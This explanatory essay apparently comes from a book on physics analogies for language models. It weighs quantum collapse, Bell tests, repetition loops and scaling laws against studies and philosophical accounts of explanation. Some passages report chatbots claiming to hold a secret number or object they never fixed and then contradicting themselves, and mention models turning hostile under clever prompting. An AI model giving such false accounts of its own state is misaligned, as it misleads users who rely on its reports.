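Adding the token to the text is what statisticians call conditioning. "Flooded again" had a probability of 0.29 at the start. Once the program has picked "flooded", every continuation that begins with another word drops out, and dividing by 0.73, the probability of "flooded", makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1. "Again" therefore gets 0.29/0.73, or about 0.4. A card player does the same when recalculating the odds for the remaining cards after an ace appears.

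Some physicists think collapse is also just an update of what an observer expects, but even then the quantum update follows a different rule from ordinary conditioning. Under ordinary conditioning, an event with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever else the observer learns. In the example with Z and X, a result that was certain had a probability of only 1/2 after another measurement, and nothing like this happens in sampling.

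Svozil points out that the earlier step, which turns the embedding of "bank" into a hidden state, isn't a collapse either, because it involves no random choice.

### Twenty questions without an object

The comparison looks more convincing in a game of twenty questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023; published in *Nature* later that year) considers a person who asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to find the object with yes-or-no questions. According to the paper, the chatbot doesn't pick an object at the start. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, and all objects that fit the answers so far remain "in superposition".

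Their evidence is that if the person gives up, the chatbot reveals its object, and the person asks it to regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

Conditional probability describes this game completely. In a version with only four possible objects, a mouse, a horse, a teapot and a piano, one host picks an object at random and sticks to it. A second host draws an object again for each question, at random from those that fit its earlier answers, and answers for that object. Asked "Is it alive?", both hosts say yes half the time. After a yes, both also say yes half the time to "Is it bigger than a suitcase?" With either host, the game ends at the horse with probability 1/4.

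Kocakir and Ugurdag tested the two kinds of host in Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which the player guesses a secret five-digit number with no repeated digit. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. In 300 simulated games with each host, the average game took 5.92 guesses, whether the host had a fixed number or drew from the numbers still consistent with its earlier answers. The second host is an ordinary program, so leaving the secret undecided until the end is not evidence of quantum physics.

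*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares the chatbot's game to the "surprise version" of twenty questions that the physicist John Wheeler described people playing. The other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each may answer as they like, provided that some word still fits all the answers. Wheeler used the story to illustrate how the result of a quantum measurement depends on what the experimenter asks, but the game itself involves no superposition.

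The rerun even counts against the quantum comparison. It works because the program can restore the conversation exactly as it was before the reveal, which nobody can do with an unknown qubit after measuring it.

A rerun that names the same object wouldn't prove that the chatbot had chosen it earlier, since greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same input. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof of an earlier one. The request to reveal the object is new text, and the model computes new hidden states from it before answering.

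### Do models commit early?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models settle on a hidden number without asking them to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about one number, such as "Is it 4?". They repeated this 200 times for each number, in a new conversation each time. If a model fixes a number before it receives the question and answers honestly, the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, they added up to less than 0.05, because these models almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about.

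A total near 1 doesn't show that a model has settled on a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. It answered yes to 7 about 60% of the time, so it was probably estimating how likely each number was to be chosen.

In 200 longer games of yes-or-no questions about objects, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173. When Huang and colleagues told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158. Most of the contradictions therefore had a cause other than the lack of a fixed object.

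*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far. Four open-weight models hosted Hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, the experimenters copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the letters so far, and one of the words they tried was the revealed one. A host that had already chosen a word should confirm that word and reject the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they had only the visible chat, and in 82% to 98% when they also had their hidden reasoning from earlier turns.

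Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no host can reliably keep a fixed secret if it sees only the public conversation. If two words still fit, the conversation is the same whichever one the host supposedly has in mind, so the probabilities of its next answer are the same too. Hidden reasoning solves the problem because the model can write the word there. Shanahan and colleagues allowed for this exception in 2023, when they mentioned that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that some newer systems keep this reasoning between turns while others discard it, so whether a chatbot can keep a secret depends on the product as well as the model.

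They also played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. In every game, it replied that it had a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT answered that only two digits were in the right place, which left no number that fitted all its answers. The picture of a set of objects that shrinks with every answer describes a host that has no secret but is perfectly consistent, and real models can be much less consistent than that.

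Commitment looks different when the question determines the answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes experiments that scored a fixed list of possible answers while Qwen3 was still reasoning. In all the main conditions, the model's preference settled before it began to write the answer, and the preferred answer usually matched the one it gave, whether or not it was correct.

Researchers can also try to read an answer from the hidden states, but that may reveal only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, but was right 86% of the time one token before. In one case in the paper, with another model and task, the hidden states revealed the eventual answer better than they revealed the candidate the model was about to mention next. In ordinary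 text, models seem to prepare very little in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in three models, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequencies.

Even an early preference for one number would differ from a person's secret choice. A model's hidden state depends only on the text so far, so any leaning towards 7 after "think of a number" is the same in every rerun. A person who plays the game twice can think of 7 the first time and 4 the second before saying anything. A model's leaning can vary between reruns only after it has written something, because the only random step is choosing the next token.

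### A superposition of characters

Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to a chatbot's personality. They compare a language model to a simulator that can produce many characters, called simulacra, and credit the idea to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. At each point in a conversation, the model maintains a "superposition" of the characters that fit the text so far. They write that "to sample a token is to collapse this superposition to a single token".

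The collapse analogy describes something real about language models. Their training text comes from many kinds of people, and a short prompt rules out few of them, so the same model can continue as a patient teacher or a jealous lover. What it has already written affects which one it continues as. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model that turns hostile after clever prompting has not revealed its true self, because there is no single character behind the others.

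They define a superposition as a distribution over characters, which is an ordinary probability distribution. The chance of the next reply is then a weighted average over characters:

P(reply | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(reply | character, text)

Suppose that, given the text so far, the assistant character is friendly with probability 0.9 and hostile with probability 0.1. A friendly assistant replies rudely 5% of the time and a hostile one 80% of the time, so the probability of a rude reply is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.125. If the program draws a rude reply, the probability that the character is hostile rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.125, or 0.64, and the probability that the next reply is also rude rises from 0.125 to 0.53.

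A single character who is rude one time in eight would give the same probability for the first reply, but the chance would still be one in eight after a rude reply. Researchers can therefore sample many continuations after polite and rude replies to test whether a set of characters predicts a model's behaviour better than a single character does. The weights are never negative and have no phase, so characters can't cancel each other as quantum amplitudes do. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters exist as separate parts inside the model.

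### Bell's inequality with animals

Some researchers have looked for quantum effects in language models with a test from physics, based on a 1964 theorem by John Bell. Two experimenters, usually called Alice and Bob, each receive one of a pair of particles. Alice chooses between two measurements, A and A′, and Bob chooses between B and B′. Every result is +1 or −1. Let E(A, B) be the average product of their results when they choose A and B. It is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they never do. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt combined the four averages into one number, now called the CHSH sum:

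S = E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B)

Suppose that each particle carries a fixed answer to both measurements that could be made on it. Write these answers as a, a′, b and b′. For every pair of particles, the sum is

a′b′ + a′b + ab′ − ab = a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs can't be greater than 2.

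Qubits in the state (00 + 11)/√2, which physicists call entangled, can exceed this limit. With the right choice of measurements, each of the four terms contributes cos 45°, or about 0.71, for a total of about 2.83, the highest value quantum mechanics allows. Experiments have confirmed values above 2 even when no signal could have travelled between the two sides in time. Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

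Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, replaced the particles with the two parts of the phrase "The Animal Acts". Alice's measurements became a choice between horse and bear (A) or between tiger and cat (A′), and Bob's became a choice between growling and whinnying (B) or between snorting and meowing (B′). For A and B together, they asked for the best example of the phrase among "The Horse Growls", "The Bear Whinnies", "The Horse Whinnies" and "The Bear Growls". The first two count as +1 and the other two as −1.

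In an earlier study, 81 people had taken this test and scored 2.42. Aerts and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT 81 times with each of two prompts. One asked for imaginative answers, which gave 2.25, and the other was neutral, which gave 3.09. Gemini scored 2.12 and 4. (One row of the published table for ChatGPT's neutral prompt doesn't match the average they calculate from it. Taken as printed, it would raise 3.09 to 3.53.)

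They conclude that ordinary probability theory doesn't apply to these answers and that words in a phrase are entangled, because the words behave differently together than alone. They see the similar results for people and chatbots as a sign that human and artificial thought are converging on the same structure.

The scores of 3.09 and 4 are already a problem for this view because they exceed the quantum limit of 2.83. If they came from a proper Bell test, they would be evidence against quantum mechanics too.

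### A program that scores 4

The proof of the classical limit uses the same a in ab and ab′, which assumes that Alice's result doesn't depend on which measurement Bob chose. In physics, the distance between the two sides supports this assumption. In the test with animals, every question lists both the animals and the sounds, so whoever answers knows both "settings".

A short program that knows both can reach the highest possible score:

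```
def answer(alice, bob):
    a = random.choice([1, -1])
    b = -a if (alice, bob) == ("A", "B") else a
    return a, b
```

The program's two results are opposite for A and B and equal for the other three pairs, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4. The program uses a coin toss and a comparison, and ordinary probability theory fully describes it.

ChatGPT's answers depend on both settings in a much more obvious way. These are its choices with the prompt that asked for imaginative answers:

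| Choice | Share with one pair of partners | Share with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, not bear | 54% with growls and whinnies | 67% with snorts and meows |
| Tiger, not cat | 62% with growls and whinnies | 15% with snorts and meows |
| Growls, not whinnies | 48% with horse and bear | 100% with tiger and cat |
| Snorts, not meows | 95% with horse and bear | 19% with tiger and cat |

ChatGPT usually chose the tiger when growling was an option and the cat when meowing was. Knowledge of which animals make which sounds is enough to produce this pattern. Physicists call it signalling when the results on one side depend on the setting on the other.

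Aerts and colleagues reply that the ban on signalling matters for particles in space, while they are studying how meaning is organized in a shared context. That is a fair description of their aim, but it doesn't justify the conclusion about probability. The limit of 2 follows from arithmetic and, whatever the questions are about, applies only if each answer stays the same when the other question changes.

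### Correcting for signalling

The psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and colleagues developed a framework called Contextuality-by-Default to deal with such data. They treat "horse or bear?" asked alongside growls and whinnies as a different random variable from "horse or bear?" asked alongside snorts and meows. They then measure how much the average answer to each question changes between its two settings. The sum of these changes, Δ, is called direct influence. Data are contextual only if direct influence can't account for how strongly the answers are linked. The limit in a CHSH test therefore rises from 2 to 2 + Δ.

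In the table above, the four shares change by 0.12, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.77. Each answer counts as +1 or −1, so its average changes by twice as much as its share, and Δ is about 3.75. ChatGPT's 2.25 would have to exceed 5.75, but no CHSH sum can be greater than 4. For the 81 people, Δ is about 3.78, so their 2.42 doesn't pass either. By this criterion, neither set of answers is contextual.

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, took signalling into account from the start. They studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Their test has three questions instead of CHSH's four. For example, BERT had to choose between "apple" and "strawberry" in each of these sentences, which all follow "There is an apple and a strawberry":

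1. The ___ is red and the same one is round.
2. The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
3. The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

No fixed assignment of adjectives to fruits makes all three sentences true. If the red one is round and the round one is sweet, then the sweet one is red, which contradicts the third sentence. Lo and colleagues built 51,966,480 sets like this one from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia.

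They applied two criteria. The first compares the contextual fraction, the smallest part of the data that fixed answers can't explain, with the signalling fraction, the smallest part that requires signalling. With three sentences, the contextual fraction has to be more than six times the signalling fraction. The contextual fraction is always 1 for these sentences, so the signalling fraction must be below 1/6. This means BERT has to give "apple" a probability between 42% and 58% in all three sentences. Only 77,118 sets (0.15%) passed.

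The second criterion, Dzhafarov's, requires Δ to be less than 2 in this test. Of all the sets, 71% (36,938,948) passed. Most were very close to the limit, because BERT tended to put the same noun in all three blanks. If it gives "apple" a probability of 99% in every sentence, Δ is 1.96, just low enough to pass.

Lo and colleagues take these results as evidence that language contains a form of quantum contextuality. They suggest that quantum methods may help with language tasks, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown such an advantage. They also found that pairs of similar nouns passed more often.

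However, the contradiction comes from the phrases "the same one" and "the other one", which the researchers wrote. BERT supplies only the probabilities of the two nouns. A fair coin in place of BERT would give "apple" 50% in every sentence and pass both criteria with the best possible score. Similar nouns pass more often because BERT gives them more nearly equal probabilities. The test measures how close those probabilities are to equal, and any system with the same probabilities would get the same result.

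### Thirty-two models and a sum that should not exceed 2

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026), in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, tried to keep the settings apart. They gave four separate copies of a model the same sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Each copy also received a different role as its setting, such as a foreign surgeon, a bus driver, a sales executive or a person haunted by past mistakes. Another call to a model converted each interpretation to +1 or −1.

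About 32,700 trials with 32 models varied the word pairs, the word order and sampling settings such as temperature. Of 1,621 combinations, 577 had a CHSH value above 2, and some reached 4. Most models' values centred on 2, but the spread varied about sixfold between models. This spread had almost no correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (−0.10), and correlated only weakly with the rate of hallucinations (−0.27) and with scores on a test of whether models object to nonsense (0.26).

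Agostino and colleagues conclude that a model produces meaning when it interprets, rather than retrieving a meaning that was already there. They argue that no fixed assignment of meanings to a model's internal states can fully explain its interpretations, which would limit attempts to understand models by studying their parts. They also see the spread as a property that existing benchmarks don't measure.

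Because no copy had information about another's role, signalling can't explain the high values. But with separate copies, every trial produces a result for all four settings, as the article describes the experiment. These results are the numbers a, a′, b and b′ in the proof, so the sum is 2 or −2 in each trial, and a plain average can't exceed 2 for any system. The values above 2 must have another source. It could be the calculation, which passes the products through a density matrix, a table that physicists use for mixtures of quantum states, or it could be answers that fit neither of the two expected meanings.

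If the four averages came from separate trials instead, chance would be enough to explain the excess. Each combination had only ten trials. With true averages of 0.5, the sum of four averages from ten trials each has a typical error of about 0.55, so a classical system with a true value of 2 would score above 2 about half the time. A spread caused by such errors would have little to do with how much a model knows. Repeating a few combinations with thousands of trials and plain averages would show whether any excess remains.

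### What contextuality can still mean

In a proper Bell test of language models, two copies run on separate computers with the same prompt and random seed, and each receives only its own setting. The shared prompt and seed fix each copy's answer to every setting in advance, so the proof applies and the CHSH sum stays at or below 2, apart from statistical error. If the sum exceeded 2 by more than that error, the engineers should check whether information is leaking between the computers.

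Contextuality still has a precise meaning for data from a single model that sees the whole question. Lo and colleagues explain that when data pass their first criterion, any explanation by hidden causes must involve more signalling than the answers themselves show. For example, each of the four-line program's answers, taken alone, is +1 half the time whatever the settings, so neither side's results show any influence from the other. But the program does compare the settings, as we can tell from its CHSH sum of 4.

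Contextuality in this sense could help researchers detect that a model uses one part of a question when answering another, even if the answer rates for each part don't change. To learn about the model, they would have to let it produce the links between answers instead of writing those links into the sentences. Attention could explain a positive result without quantum mechanics, because it lets a transformer use both parts of the question at once.

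## Explanation: what an analogy still lacks

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, a comparison with physics can predict what a language model does without explaining why. Philosophers of science disagree about what else an explanation needs, so the same physical account can count as an explanation under one theory but not another.

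### What counts as an explanation

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from laws and particular facts. By this standard, in the comparison between a spring and a circuit, you can explain why the mass takes 0.31 seconds for a full swing by deriving that number from its equation of motion. But this standard is too easy to meet. You can also use the equation to derive the spring's stiffness from the mass and the period, even though the quick swing doesn't make the spring stiff.

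In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward avoids this problem by asking what would change under an intervention. A stiffer spring would shorten the period. Doubling the mass would lengthen the period to 0.44 seconds without changing the stiffness. Stiffness therefore helps explain the period, but not the other way around.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver demand more. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), they argue that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and its equations to causal relations among them. One of their examples concerns people who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. In 1985 the physicist Hermann Haken and colleagues described this with an equation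 for the phase difference φ between the fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Parallel movement, with φ at 180°, is stable only while b is greater than a/4. If b/a falls as the fingers speed up, the equation predicts the switch. But a and b don't stand for any particular nerve or muscle, so Kaplan and Craver hold that the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend models that leave out almost all detail. They discuss a simulation in which identical particles hop along a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few rules. On a large scale, the particles flow through a pipe as a real liquid does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. No liquid consists of particles on a grid, but Batterman and Rice hold that the simulation explains the flow because physicists can show that the differences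 don't matter on that scale. Systems that behave alike on a large scale despite different details belong to the same universality class. A defender of Kaplan and Craver could reply that the features the grid shares with real liquids, such as the conservation of momentum, fully explain the flow. On either view, someone has to show that the omitted details are irrelevant.

### A model that repeats itself

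Language models sometimes write the same words over and over. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave a model from the Pythia family the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It repeated itself 82% of the time. In one loop, it kept writing that the ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes. Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping has returned in models that reason at length before answering.

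Huo and Johnson's tipping formula, which they derived by treating tokens as spins, describes a loop as the result of a competition between vectors. Solved for n, it gives the number of copies of B after which D takes over:

n = (A·B − A·D) exp(A·B) / ((B·D − B·B) exp(B·B))

With the vectors from their example, n is 2.65, so the model switches after three copies of B. The formula also predicts what would happen under other conditions. If a different prompt doubled the gap between A·B and A·D without changing A·B, n would be 5.3, and the model would write six copies of B before switching. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, propose changing the prompt or the training in this way to delay or prevent bad output.

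Huo and Johnson also predicted more repetition when poor training leaves a model with a smaller effective vocabulary, and they note that smaller models do repeat themselves more. That is weak support, because small models differ from large ones in many other ways.

Their 2026 version has many layers, each of which mixes more of the prompt into the later positions. This delays the switch, but in their simplified calculations the delay hardly grows after about five layers. The formula leaves out token positions, learned matrices, feed-forward steps and all but one attention head per layer. Huo and Johnson also removed the feed-forward steps and layer normalization from GPT-2, and the model still fell into repetition, though with different words, so attention is enough to cause loops. But this experiment can't show whether the loops come from a general competition between vectors or from a more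 specific operation that attention heads carry out.

One candidate for such an operation is copying by induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. Their research group had earlier found these heads in two-layer models without feed-forward steps. Suppose that the text so far is A B C A B. Two heads in different layers work together to continue it:

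1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds information about the preceding token to each position. The hidden state at C now carries the information that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B has a query that matches positions preceded by B. The match is C.
3. The induction head copies information about C to the final position, which raises the logit of C.

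If the model then writes C, the same steps lead to A, then to B, and the text can go round indefinitely.

The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where grammar and facts can't help. In their experiments, the heads formed in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Copying helps with this because a model that has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" can continue with "sat on the mat". A loop may be the same copying ability operating where it shouldn't.

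Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads more than 50,000 times across their models. They describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward steps, but only correlational for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

The two accounts make different predictions when only the order of the words changes. An induction head favours "fox" after the prompt "red fox blue bird red" and "bird" after "red bird blue fox red". The single-layer tipping formula ignores position, so it has to favour the same next word after both prompts, because they contain the same words and end in the same one. Repeated random sequences are a longer version of this test, and models with induction heads pass it. However, the tipping formula can deal with a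 change from accurate sentences to false ones, which a copying rule cannot do unless the false sentence is already in the text.

### Starting a loop and keeping it going

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The model was given ten labelled examples and then had to recognize strings with a pattern, such as XHXH. Switching off one induction head had little effect, but switching off three or more lowered the share of patterns it recognized by about 76 percentage points. On two similar tasks with word pairs, the share fell by 53 to 63 points. Removing these heads is a poor way to stop repetition loops, because the model's output also began to break down without them.

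A better target may be repetition neurons, feed-forward units that become more active once a text starts repeating. Doan and colleagues found them by comparing the 30 tokens before and after that point in 1,000 texts. Switching off these units in the last layers lowered pattern recognition by up to 60%, but switching them off in the middle layers reduced repetition and did little harm to pattern recognition. The tipping formula contains no feed-forward units, so it can't lead researchers to this remedy. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that turning certain features up or down changes how much a model repeats, with a stronger effect in GPT-2 than in larger models.

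One paper deserves little weight, although it seems to settle the matter in favour of induction heads. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that these heads cause repetition by overpowering all the others, but Shuxun Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, less than seven months after it appeared.

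Induction heads also seem to explain why a loop continues better than why it starts. Mahaut and Franzon took loops that Pythia had fallen into by itself and wrote a second prompt for each that already contained the repeated passage twice. Both prompts led to the same output, but different heads supported it. For example, head 12 in layer 8 favoured continuing the loop in the first case and breaking it in the second. Two other heads supported both kinds of loop, but when the model had started the loop itself, they reached full strength only after the passage had appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts these loops and that copying then takes over. They estimated each head's influence from its output without switching the head off, so their causal explanation still needs to be tested.

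In reasoning models, getting stuck may trigger loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 samples with loops and 50 without. Just before a loop of repeated statements, the model attended unusually strongly to words where its predictions of how to continue had been uncertain. Loops of repeated numbers had different triggers.

Other researchers look for the cause in the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports that when Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more repetitive texts, the model repeated itself more. This is compatible with the circuit account, since other studies have found that repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form.

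Training data can't be the full explanation, however. Vera Zúñiga started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, let them see only the last two tokens at each step, and always took the most probable next token. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever in 43% of cases. GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of texts, did so in only 5%. The largest GPT-Neo model most often reached a line break, in 59% of cases, but almost never stayed there. Vera Zúñiga warns that adding nine tokens of earlier text can change such results completely, so they describe how models treat fragments and may not apply to ordinary prompts.

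Huo and Johnson's theory could explain this difference, because D repeats only if its dot product with itself is large enough. They could test this by calculating from each model's vectors whether a line break should follow a line break, and comparing the predictions with what Pythia and GPT-Neo do.

Neither account, in its simple form, explains the opposite failure, in which a model told to repeat a single word drifts into unrelated text. Copying and tipping should both get stronger with every repetition, so the model should keep repeating the word. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) link the failure to attention sinks, a tendency of models to give the first token in a text far more attention than the others.

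Hempel would probably have favoured the tipping account, because it derives a number from an equation and a few vectors. By Woodward's standard, the circuit account does better, because researchers can switch off a head and observe the result, though experiments that changed attention layers also give tipping some support. The circuit account's advantage is larger by Kaplan and Craver's standard, because an induction head is a part of the network. The vectors B and D in the tests on real models are averages over phrases that the researchers wrote, and like the phase difference between two fingers, they are not parts of the system they describe.

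Huo and Johnson could answer that theirs is a minimal model in Batterman and Rice's sense, but they would then have to show that what they left out is irrelevant. Their prediction was right in 19 of 21 cases across several model families, which is a start. But the learned matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and the example with the fox and the bird shows that leaving out positions can change the answer.

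### A learning curve from two measurements

Physicists have more fully explained another property of language models, how quickly they improve with more training data. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The loss typically falls as a power of the number of training tokens P, and companies use such curves to plan their training. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent of this power law from two properties of the text.

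One property is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. The measured strength of the link falls roughly as n^(−β). The other is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum as the context grows. The part above the minimum shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of tokens of context.

A model can learn from a link only if the link stands out from chance patterns in the training data. These have a size of about 1/√P, so the greatest usable distance n* is where the two are equal:

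n*^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss comes from the context it can't yet use. That excess is proportional to n*^(−γ), which gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent, γ/(2β), is 0.185. Ten times as much data should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 and the predicted cut is 28%.

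Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margin of error for all 8 points on the WikiText curve and up to 10 of the first 12 on the TinyStories curve. The theory also implies that the curves for different context lengths fall onto a single curve after rescaling by n^γ and n^(2β), and they did.

The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the error fell faster than the overall curve. They could not count every possible context to find γ, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models, which means the prediction is not fully independent of the models. But γ describes how loss depends on context length, while the prediction is about how loss depends on the amount of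 data. Different kinds of model also gave nearly the same γ.

This theory can also be used to answer what-if questions. If links between tokens in TinyStories weakened more slowly, with β at 0.65 and γ unchanged, the exponent would be 0.25, and ten times as much data would cut the excess loss by 44%. Replacing a GPT-2-style model with a LLaMA-style one should not change the exponent, and it didn't in the experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks belong to one universality class, while simpler methods, which can't learn long contexts as quickly, fall outside it. This is the kind of evidence Batterman and Rice ask for. Kaplan and Craver could still object that the theory has no variable for any part of the network.

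The theory has been tested only on a small scale, with usable contexts of a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

News reports can make such results sound broader than they are. The German magazine Spektrum reported that researchers had solved the riddle of language models with an explanation from theoretical physics. The report was probably about *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), by Alexander Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan. Pehlevan's group at Harvard publicized the paper under a more modest title, *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026).

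The toy model is ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and penalizes large weights. Atanasov and colleagues show that random variation in the training data has the same average effect as a larger penalty. Suppose that there are half as many inputs as training examples and that the inputs are independent with variance 1. If both numbers are large, a penalty λ acts like a penalty κ would with unlimited data, where

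λ = κ − 0.5κ/(1 + κ)

A penalty of 0.75 then acts like a penalty of 1. Physicists call this kind of replacement renormalization, and here it is an exact result in the limit of large numbers. It explains the errors of ridge regression very well. But ridge regression uses features chosen in advance, whereas a language model learns its own during training. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore think that theories with fixed features are of limited use for language models.

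### Why an analogy can feel like an explanation

People may accept a physical analogy as an explanation because it seems to describe a deeper level. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested a similar effect in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, by stating that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which had no bearing on the argument. On a scale from −3 to +3, 81 adults without training in neuroscience gave these average ratings:

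| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant sentence barely raised the ratings of good explanations, but it raised those of bad ones from negative to slightly positive. Students in a neuroscience course were also misled, but experts were not.

Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found the same effect among college students, and adding pictures of brains to the text did not strengthen it. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect that varied widely between studies. It was stronger when the same people saw explanations both with and without neuroscience.

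In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor asked whether neuroscience is special. They wrote explanations of findings in six fields, from physics to social science. Some versions added irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes, such as chemistry in a biology explanation. People tended to prefer these versions across the sciences.

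The prestige of physics alone probably doesn't account for this. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more appealing than irrelevant information from the "hard" sciences did. People may want a lower level of explanation that seems connected to the subject. "Tokens are spins" could have this appeal because it sounds like a description of what tokens are made of. None of these experiments used analogies for AI, but an experiment that did would be easy to run. Researchers could show people the same account of repetition with and without the sentence about spins and ask how well it explains the loops.

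Equations can impress people in a similar way. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the research in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. One abstract had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. This is a reason to be careful with formulas like the one for information gravity, where the mathematics is correct but adds nothing to the explanation.

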